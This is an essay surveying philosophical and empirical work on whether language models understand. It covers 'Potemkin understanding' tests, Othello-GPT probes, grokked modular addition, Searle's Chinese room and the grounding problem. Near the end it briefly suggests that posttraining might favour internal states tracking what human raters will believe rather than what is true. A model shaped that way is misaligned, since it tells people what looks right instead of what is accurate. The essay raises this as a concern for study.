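5. give the right explanation when she sees the steamed-up mirror
6. give the right explanation when she sees the fogged spectacles

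The similar cases carry most of the weight, because a child who had simply memorised her father's sentence could manage much of the rest.

Other philosophers say that understanding requires "grasping". Jonathan Kvanvig says it means grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm describes it as seeing how the parts of something depend on one another. Henk de Regt thinks scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory they can use well enough to see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation.

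"Grasping" is a metaphor, and much depends on how one interprets it. Hills treats it as a kind of control over the link between an explanation and what it explains, which shows in the abilities on her list. James Woodward, as Chen and colleagues report, takes it to be the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether the mirror would have steamed up if someone had warmed the glass first. De Regt's standard is also a skill. On these readings, grasping adds nothing to a well-chosen list of abilities.

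Talk of seeing connections suggests that understanding also requires an internal model of what depends on what. If a girl correctly predicts that a bottle from the fridge will mist over, that a heated mirror will stay clear and that opening the window will help, and does as well in cases nobody has prepared her for, it's hard to see how she could do this unless something in her head tracked temperature and damp, or she were Block's machine. So the model looks more like an explanation of her abilities than an additional requirement. Having the model without the abilities wouldn't be enough. Chen and colleagues imagine someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation although a study of her brain shows that it encodes the law. We would hesitate to say she understands the law.

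Some philosophers think that grasping also involves conscious imagining, which is a different sort of requirement. But feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. Students can feel that they understand a lecture and then fail the exercises.

### Potemkin understanding

If understanding is a range of abilities, a system might have some of them but lack others that nearly always accompany them in people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write lines that follow it, and then, when asked, recognises that its lines don't rhyme. They named the pattern after Potemkin villages, the fake façades of Russian legend.

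They define it with some simple mathematics. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that sorts every relevant string into valid uses (1) and invalid ones (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might actually have. People go wrong in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ that catches all human mistakes:

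$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers a set of questions that would prove understanding in a person, but still interprets the concept incorrectly. An exam written for people is guaranteed to test understanding in language models only if the models can misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, and in no others.

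For the main experiment, the researchers used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then checked whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

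| Task | What the model had to do | Errors overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Generation | Write an example that meets given constraints | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The published classification rate of 0.55 is double the actual error rate, because guessing would give 50% errors and the researchers scaled the rate so that 1 would stand for guessing. They also simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that it predicted later success only slightly better than the definition alone.

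A further test measured incoherence by checking whether models contradicted themselves. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time, which suggests that this kind of incoherence isn't inherent to language models.

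In the last procedure, which was automatic, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote new questions on the same concept, answered them and graded its own answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Across models, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the procedure misses cases where a model marks its own wrong answer as correct. But it is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some could come from arithmetic slips or misreading the question.

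*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the keystone idea itself, because students often memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding much. The study by Mancoridis and colleagues also lacks the human baseline that the parity test requires, a serious gap, so it can't show how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. They answer with examples of errors that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make, but a selection of striking errors can't show how common such errors are among people. For the psychological biases, experts labelled 40 replies from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable readers might disagree with some of those labels.

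The critic accuses the team of inflating its numbers and halves them all. Halving them all goes too far, since the generation and editing rates were never doubled. The critic makes a better point about the reasoning models, which contradicted themselves less about their own examples but did no better on the automatic procedure. Neither side has an explanation for this difference. Despite these objections, the critic doubts that people would make errors as often as the models did, and accepts the study as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

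All seven models are long superseded, and the closest tests of newer ones measure related gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an item belongs to a set with how well they list its items. On one kind of problem, with their reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging, but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing. Both models had a large gap on computer code. So they were still better at recognising a correct answer than at producing the full set of them, at least when they couldn't write out intermediate steps.

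*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the potemkins. Models had to work out the rules of an imaginary physical world and then restate them in a usable form. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials. In the other two, it dropped or distorted a rule it had stated correctly one stage earlier. GPT-5.5 got the content right all five times but failed three trials because its rules were bloated or poorly connected. Fifteen trials across three models are too few to estimate a rate, and they give no reason to expect the 2025 error rates from today's models. They do show that the gap between stating a rule and using it had not disappeared by mid-2026.

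The potemkin study found that language models performed badly, though people often cite it as proof that they lack "real" understanding behind good performance. The study applied a demanding functional standard. Every failure it counted was a failure to classify, write, edit or grade something, and a model that did all of these reliably would have passed, regardless of what it was made of or whether it felt anything. In Hills's terms, the models could explain a concept but were much worse at applying it to new cases.

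Block's objection applies to the definition of understanding as $f = f^*$ because the definition is purely functional. It concerns only which strings a system accepts, so an endless table with the right entries would satisfy it. The definition is also too strict if taken literally, because one wrong verdict on one odd poem makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, and hardly anyone would count as understanding slant rhyme. Treating understanding as a matter of degree avoids this second problem.

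### Looking for a model inside

The internal-model requirement is stricter than Block's minimal condition, which is only that a system reuse parts of its process. Some of the system's states must also stand for the things it understands.

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a state to stand for something. Millière and Buckner describe two widely accepted conditions. The state must carry information about the thing (the information condition), and the system must use that information (the use condition). The grammar experiments tested these conditions in turn.

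The two conditions don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state represents whatever triggers it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual solution appeals to the state's function. Evolution selected the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so responding to a bee is a mistake. Training can play the same role in a network, because it strengthens states that help with the task.

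Researchers can also test whether a particular error comes from a false representation. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether its internal state represents the subject as plural at that point, switch it to singular, and see whether the verb changes.

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, which then flip to the mover's colour. A disc can change sides many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists, without giving it the board or the rules. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the researchers excluded games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible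 games, from its training, and it still made legal moves in them.

Li's team then trained a second, small network to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The complexity of this decoder raised a doubt, because a sufficiently complex decoder might also find the jet stream in a climate model that has no variable for it, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Neel Nanda and colleagues answered much of this doubt by showing that a very simple decoder could read the whole board almost perfectly when it looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

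To test whether the network used its internal record of the board, both teams altered that record, for example by flipping one disc. Othello-GPT then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Li compares the network to a crow that overhears two people calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch laid out like the board. If they rearrange the seeds and the crow's next call fits the new layout, the crow must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

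Beckmann and Queloz add that the network's internal directions for neighbouring squares lie next to one another, so a plot of them looks like the board. This is weaker evidence because they didn't check whether the network uses the arrangement, and Li's team saw traces of a similar pattern when they applied the method to random data.

### The bag of heuristics

Researchers who later traced how Othello-GPT computes the board found what they called a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single compact procedure. This is a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. One rule updates certain squares only if someone has just played A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons act as clocks and make edge squares more likely late in the game. Nanda's team had already noticed that during the last few moves of a game, the network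 relied less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler methods work well enough when few squares are left.

Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers behind the potemkin study, had earlier tested, without examining a network's internals, whether it treats two routes to the same street corner alike. A transformer trained on New York taxi rides predicted the next turn very well. But Chen and colleagues report that the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, and its directions often failed when Vafa's team forced it to take detours.

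These findings are consistent with the intervention experiments. Othello-GPT has states that track the squares and guide its moves, so it meets the information and use conditions, even though it computes those states with many rough rules. Still, a collection of rough rules is more likely to have gaps, and the taxi network shows that good predictions in ordinary traffic may not reveal them.

Millière and Buckner mention a still stronger requirement, that a world model should let a system try out possible futures before it acts. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. But it was trained only to predict the next move, so the lack of planning is weak evidence about whether it understands the board.

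### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to distinguish three tiers of understanding by what happens inside the model. The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the many appearances of one thing, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The next is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects concepts into facts and tracks changes in those facts. Their main example of this is Othello-GPT. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model finds a rule that unifies many facts.

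Their example of a principle is addition on a clock with 113 positions instead of 12. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on some of these sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its score on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

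The researchers worked out what it had learned. For several whole numbers $k$, the network turns each number into an angle, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ as the step size, and combines the angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b).$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by, in essence,

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest. A single slow frequency would barely separate it from nearby wrong answers. With $k=1$, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer 13. With $k=30$, 12 scores about −0.10. The network combined five frequencies, which together give the right answer a clearly higher score than any other.

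The team switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that this circuit had been growing while the test score was still poor. The test score jumped once a penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers. The network got every training sum right throughout that time, so its training score did not reveal the change.

Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit satisfies the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, in a functional sense. That seems too generous by Hills's list. The network can work out new sums, but it can't follow or give an explanation of why 55 + 71 is 13. GPT-4o, by contrast, explained the rule for rhyme schemes but couldn't apply it. If "understanding" covers both explaining and applying, each system has about half of it, and it would be more informative to say which of the two abilities each system has.

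The circuit also comes from a toy network trained on one task. Beckmann and Queloz describe full-sized language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. For example, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 estimates that the total is about 92, separately works out the last digit, and combines the two results to get 95. Bad mechanisms can also override good ones. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to the content.

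Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good behaviour alone doesn't justify trusting a model as we trust people, who can override their shortcuts and look for simple principles. People do this less often than one would like, but a model's long run of correct answers may still come from a principle, many shortcuts or a mix of both, and these will fail in different cases.

### Is an internal model an extra condition?

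A causal-role definition defines understanding as having an internal model, so requiring such a model adds no further condition. Under this definition, a system understands Othello when it has internal states that carry information about the board and guide its moves.

Someone who prefers a capacity definition should treat the internal model as evidence, because nobody ever observes a system's performance across the whole range of cases. If we knew the system would do well on all of them, learning that it has a model would add almost nothing to our predictions of what it will do, except in freakish cases like Block's. Halfway through its training, the addition network got every sum it had practised right, and only testing it on new sums or inspecting the network could have shown how little this record revealed about its ability to add. New sums are easy to test, but for a system that will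 give directions in a city where any street may close, inspecting the map it uses could save a great deal of testing.

The demand does become an extra condition when people ask for a model that is complete, consistent and tidy, because human mental maps are not. Many Americans wrongly believe that Reno, Nevada, lies east of San Diego, because Nevada is mostly east of California, yet they understand their country's geography well enough to drive across it. A requirement of perfect coherence therefore fails the parity test, though coherence is a sensible scale for comparing how well two systems understand a city. Anyone who wants to set a threshold on that scale should be able to point to a task that goes wrong below it. The taxi network's trouble with detours is a good example. Claude 3.5's untidy method of adding 36 and 59 would count only if someone found sums on which it fails.

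## Does understanding require consciousness or contact with the world?

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers and however orderly the process that produces them. If he was right, a computer could give flawless directions from a complete internal map of New York and still understand nothing about the city. Other critics think computers fail to understand because they lack conscious experience, or because their words aren't connected to the things they name. People often conflate these objections, although they rest on different premises.

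### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose software answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it, and Schank's software could make similar inferences. Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He didn't object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

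John Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room with several batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows an English rulebook to choose which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another a set of questions, and the symbols he returns answers, but he doesn't know this. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories, and he understands only the English ones.

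The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the core of the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 only spells out what strong AI claims, so the thought experiment has to establish premise 2.

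Accepting premise 2 doesn't require any view about consciousness. The man in the room can't pick out a hamburger when someone says the Chinese word for it, and he can't translate any of the story into English. By Alison Hills's list of abilities, he doesn't understand the story. Functional definitions therefore support Searle's claim about the man, and the dispute is about whether anything else in the room understands.

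Searle later generalised the argument. He held that programs are purely formal, or syntactic, whereas minds have meaningful contents. Since syntax by itself isn't sufficient for meaning, he concluded, programs by themselves aren't sufficient for minds. David Chalmers answered with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. His point is that a running program, unlike one sitting on a shelf, is a physical process with effects of its own.

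### Three replies and Searle's answers

Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the symbols mean. Searle also found it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could together understand something the person alone doesn't. By the same reasoning, he thought, his stomach would understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is weak because nobody has a way to interpret a stomach's output as sensible answers to questions.

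The memorising case is better, but it assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. Jack Copeland replied that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve those equations ourselves. David Cole asked what would happen if someone wrote to the room in Chinese to ask how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast. The replies wouldn't describe Searle. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone with different memories and opinions, so Searle's own ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands. Searle set out to prove that the system doesn't understand, and these points show that he hasn't, though they don't show that it does.

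Proponents of the robot reply argue that the computer needs a body to understand. With a camera and moving limbs, it could connect its word for hamburgers to actual hamburgers. Searle noted that its proponents were conceding part of his case, that shuffling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and he still understands nothing. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the head is the wrong kind of link between a word and the world, not that every link would fail.

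Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he no longer has the evidence he used in the original room, where he could report from the inside that he didn't understand, because nobody can give such a report for the pipes.

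Searle's deeper answer to the brain-simulator reply was that a simulation copies the wrong things about the brain. He compared understanding to lactation, since no one expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. But a computer simulation of an adding machine does add. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like milk or more like addition. Someone who defines understanding by what a system can do already treats it like addition, and Searle's example of water pipes simulating a brain gives them no reason to change their mind. Even so, simulating pain may not produce pain.

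More recently, Kim argued in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese room is persuasive because it relies on an outdated picture of a fixed rulebook in which no symbol bears any relation to another. A trained network, by contrast, has internal states in which related words lie close together. However, Searle meant his argument to cover any formal procedure, and the room can be changed so that the person does a language model's arithmetic by hand. If the model used a trillion weights for each token, that would take about two trillion multiplications and additions, or roughly 63,000 years per token at one operation a second. The person would still learn no Chinese, so Kim's objection doesn't refute premise 2.

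The change of scale does weaken our sense that nothing else in the room could understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point by imagining a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He sees no glow because he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light.

### Intentionality and experience

Searle concluded in 1980 that no program is sufficient for intentionality, which he defined in a footnote as the feature by which mental states are "directed at or about objects and states of affairs in the world". For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather, but free-floating anxiety isn't about anything in particular.

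Searle's 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, where he allows that some other chemistry might produce consciousness and intentionality. The word doesn't appear in any of his premises, so Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* is almost right to claim that the paper never mentions it. By 2010 Searle was describing the argument as a demonstration that a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument doesn't directly support this version.

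According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle distinguished two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. A printed sentence has derived intentionality, which it gets from the people who write and read it, while minds have intrinsic intentionality. Searle identified the intrinsic kind with conscious intentionality. If he was right, a system without experience has no thoughts about anything and so can't understand. Without this premise, an unconscious system could still have thoughts about hamburgers, provided something connected its states to hamburgers in the right way.

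The premise that only conscious states can be about something is hard to defend, since a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. According to Nonzero, Searle answered that unconscious states count if they could become conscious. But a fielder's brain tracks where a ball will land using states that may never reach awareness, and those states guide the fielder's hand to the ball. Anyone who denies that they are about the ball needs to explain why, and the Chinese room argument doesn't provide that explanation.

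### The case for a consciousness condition

A more direct argument starts from how people experience understanding. Pepperell (2022), in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, uses Picasso's *Still Life with Lemons*, a 1910 cubist painting that many people first see as a jumble of lines. A second copy has some of the objects outlined and labelled, including a key, a fruit bowl and a lemon. After studying it, viewers can usually find those objects in the original, and they experience the same picture differently, often with some pleasure. Pepperell cites evidence that people who have learned to read a few cubist paintings recognise more objects, and faster, in new ones. On Pepperell's view, consciousness partly explains why people outperform machines at some tasks.

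The viewers' experience and ability changed together, but the change in experience may not have produced the change in ability, because the outlines also taught the viewers which patches of paint belong together. A better test would check whether anyone improved even though the paintings looked no different to them. Pepperell also acknowledges that some understanding comes from step-by-step analysis, without sudden insight.

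Part of Pepperell's conclusion follows from defining "machine understanding" as human-like understanding in a machine. Pepperell counts consciousness among the properties that make understanding human-like, so an unconscious machine can't have machine understanding, however well it performs. Pepperell uses "artificial understanding" for what unconscious systems already do.

Aphantasia poses a problem for philosophers who tie grasping to conscious imagining. People with aphantasia report that they can't form mental pictures. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, is one of them, and he helped work out how computers can draw curved surfaces. It would be odd to say that he didn't understand curved surfaces. A defender can reply that imagining needn't be visual, but then it is unclear what imagining adds to the ability to work out what would happen if things were different.

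Requiring experience for understanding is most plausible when the subject is itself an experience. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that to understand "slippery" is partly to have nearly fallen. Similarly, someone who has never grieved is missing something about grief, however much they have read about it. This argument doesn't extend to subjects such as orbits or tax law, which are not experiences.

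Defays also reports that Chalmers distinguishes three ways of understanding something: being able to explain it, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it. If two people agree about which of these apply to a chatbot, any remaining disagreement about whether it understands may be only about what the word means.

### A chatbot that does everything and feels nothing

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, separate ability from conscious experience with an imaginary chatbot called Z. Z only performs mathematical operations on its input, and anyone can inspect its code, training data and weights. It does better than people on every current or possible future language test, supposedly without any conscious experience. Z is the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without conscious experience.

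Goldstein and Stanovsky offer two definitions of understanding. A system functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It consciously understands the task if there is also something it is like to be that system. The two authors don't choose between these definitions. They think researchers who argue about language models often have different definitions in mind without realising it.

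Someone might answer that whether Z understands depends on how it works, since Z could be Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a finite table or a shallow cue must fail on some input, so a system that never fails can't be relying on either. Others say that Z is impossible because nothing could do so well without being conscious. They may be right, but then consciousness is a cause of good performance, and a definition of a skill needn't list the skill's causes.

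The strongest case against the condition is that Z can do everything for which we normally value understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case that supports the same conclusion. Whenever anyone asks an imaginary man for the sum of 5 and 7, he consciously experiences hearing a question about 10 and 14, yet he always replies "12". If that experience were the essential part of understanding, he would be misunderstanding a question that he always answers correctly.

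The encyclopedia also sketches an argument that natural selection couldn't have favoured the experience of understanding, because predators and mates couldn't have told zombies from people who really understood. The argument works only if experience makes no difference to behaviour, which many people who think consciousness evolved would deny.

The consciousness condition fails the prediction test for Z by construction. If Z passes every possible chemistry test, learning that it has no experience doesn't help us predict how it will do at chemistry. In real systems, consciousness might improve performance, as Pepperell suspects, but performance tests would then detect the improvement.

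The purpose test gives a more mixed result. Whether it is wrong to mistreat a machine plausibly depends on whether it can suffer, so consciousness matters a great deal to its moral status. Understanding is a poor guide to whether something can suffer, since a newborn baby can suffer while understanding very little, and Z might understand everything without feeling anything. People deciding how to treat a machine can ask directly whether it is conscious, and making consciousness part of "understanding" would only make it harder to say that Z is a good chemist. The exception is when someone wants to be understood by a person who shares their experience, as a widow may well want to talk to someone who has felt what she is going through.

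Someone could deny that the chatbot Z understands because it has never had a body or handled any of the things it talks about, whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky assume that anyone who denies that Z understands must be requiring consciousness, because only consciousness separates a zombie from a person. That is true of a zombie that matches a person atom for atom, but Z differs from a person in these other ways too.

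### The dictionary and the octopus

Suppose you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead you only to more Chinese words. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between words or internal states and the things in the world they are about, and a dictionary can't supply it to someone who starts with none. Millière and Buckner note that a language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

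Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, for them, is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ matches an expression $e$ with a communicative intent $i$. A text corpus contains only the expressions. In their view, no amount of $E$ will reveal which $i$ goes with which $e$.

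They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen land, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, and when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, a compliment is enough of a reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

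The octopus argument has poorly predicted what text-trained models can do. The octopus had overheard only two people, while language models are trained on text that includes survival manuals, and today's chatbots can provide plenty of information about bears. Defays describes an experiment in which Thibaut Giraud asked a model trained only on text to draw a sheep with simple graphics commands, and the result was recognisable. When someone asked ChatGPT how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, it suggested putting the flat, heavy things at the bottom. The stacking puzzle is well known, so it might have appeared in the training data, but the general pattern is hard to explain by memorised answers.

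Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that the octopus wouldn't know what its words meant even if it gave excellent advice. In that case grounding is an extra condition, and they need an argument for it other than the octopus's failure to give useful advice about the bear.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person because of a chain of use that leads back to an occasion when someone gave that person the name. You can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if all you know about him is that he was a physicist. According to Millière and Buckner, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words in a language model's training data already belong to such chains, so a model that picks them up can refer to Feynman too, without any contact with him.

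This reply has to assume that the model belongs to the community of speakers, or at least carries on its practice. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before, and it isn't clear that language models have intentions. Steffen Koch thinks the models' design serves the same purpose, since developers build them to continue the patterns of earlier use. Jessica Pepp thinks this intention isn't needed, because people can pass a name on by repeating it mechanically.

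Even if the reply succeeds, reference is not evidence of understanding, because on Kripke's account an ignorant speaker can refer to things. An encyclopaedia also refers to Feynman by name, but nobody thinks the book understands physics. Emma Borg accepts that the words of language models have meaning in this inherited way, but denies that the models have intentionality of their own.

### Meaning as conceptual role

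Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes mostly from a concept's role, or how it relates to other concepts, rather than from reference. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing that exists, yet both are meaningful. On their view, text is full of evidence about the relations between concepts.

Nonzero gives a simplified picture of how a network might store them. Place some animals on a graph by how deadly and how fast they are: a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance from rattlesnake to scorpion is

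$$\sqrt{(8-5)^2 + (3-2)^2} \approx 3.2,$$

and from rattlesnake to tiger it is about 7.3, so the rattlesnake is more like the scorpion. Real models use thousands of dimensions. But Nonzero labelled the axes "lethality" and "speed", and the network has only the numbers. Searle would say that the meaning is in the labels.

A better defence is that the pattern of distances matches the world. Kim states this as a condition on a mapping $f$ from things to internal states:

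$$R_Z\big(f(w_i), f(w_j)\big) \approx R_W(w_i, w_j).$$

Here $R_W$ describes how two things in the world are related, and $R_Z$ measures how similar the states for them are. Kim's evidence is indirect. Models trained on images and models trained on text arrange concepts more similarly as they improve, and Kim thinks the best explanation is that both kinds of data come from the same world. Later work found that correcting for network size removes much of the overall similarity, though models still tend to agree on which concepts are close neighbours. Both kinds of data also reflect human choices, since people choose what to photograph and what to write about.

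A match in structure can still leave a word's meaning undetermined. If someone swapped "left" and "right", in their spatial senses, in everything ever written, every relation among the words would stay the same, and one of the two would still name the hand most people write with. A learner who had only those relations would have nothing to make "left" mean left rather than right. The chain of use settles the meaning, because the speakers who passed the word on were using it for left. The two replies therefore work better together than either does alone.

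Millière and Buckner list other objections to this theory. If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all other concepts, any change of mind would seem to change the meaning of every concept. In Ned Block's version, a concept's role also includes its connections to the senses and to action, which a text-only model lacks.

### Functions acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply to language models the idea that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, as a state in a frog's brain represents flies. Pretraining selects states that help to predict text, which seems to give them a function only within language. But when people reward a model for factually accurate answers during posttraining, training favours states that track the facts, and this gives those states the function of representing the world. A camera or a body would then be neither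 necessary nor sufficient for a model to have grounded states.

The reply depends on the assumptions that a state's function determines its content and that people reward accuracy. But human raters can reward only what looks accurate to them, so training might instead favour states that track what raters will believe. This problem is smaller for tasks such as programming, where a program can check whether the answer works.

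Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, raises a different difficulty. Schüle thinks posttraining mostly adjusts a model's output and leaves its internal representation much as it was, and points out that earlier GPT models could do much the same things with words before posttraining was used. If so, two models could have nearly the same internal states, but only the posttrained one would have thoughts about the world. That is strange, though anyone who thinks history matters to meaning should expect it.

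### Models that name new things

Language models seem able to name new things. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters, make up a name for one part of it, and go on using the name. No earlier speaker named that part, so the name can't get its reference from the training data. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. It challenges their own view that language models are a cultural technology, like a library, whose words get their meaning from the people who wrote the original texts.

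Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain what it does. On this view, the model may intend its new word to name part of the drawing. Critics will object that we also say a thermostat "wants" the room warmer. The reply has to be that we can explain a thermostat without attributing wants to it, while nobody can yet explain most of what a language model does from its weights alone. But then whether the model has intentions depends partly on our ignorance, which is uncomfortable. Pepp suggests that new names need only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. Researchers would then have to say what that ability is in a network. They could look for an internal state that tracks that part of the drawing and test whether altering it changes how the model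 uses the name.

### What failures would a lack of grounding predict?

Requiring direct contact with everything one understands would fail the parity test, because people don't meet that requirement. People blind from birth use colour words sensibly, and people today can understand who Napoleon was without having met him. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is compatible with this, because someone who has connected a few words to the world can define the rest in terms of them. A text-only model, unlike a person, has no such words to start from.

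People write so much about the physical world that text preserves a good deal of its layout. Kim reports that Llama-2 models, trained only on text, encode the geographic coordinates of places. Like the examples of the sheep and the stack of eggs, this finding counts against the expectation that a model trained only on text would be bad at anything people learn by moving around and handling things.

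A text-only model fails at questions about particular things in front of the person asking, such as whether a mushroom they have found is safe to eat. But a botanist on the telephone has the same trouble, and we don't conclude that the botanist lacks an understanding of mushrooms. The botanist could tell after seeing the mushroom, so the fair comparison is with a model that can see.

Models that can process images are now common. Nonzero observes that if someone points a phone camera at an apple, a model will name it, say that it is a fruit and suggest a pie. This is a real case of what the robot reply to Searle imagined, a program connected to a camera. Searle's answer would be that the camera only supplies more symbols. That answer doesn't predict that the model will fail at any task, so someone who gives it is no longer making a claim about what ungrounded systems can't do.

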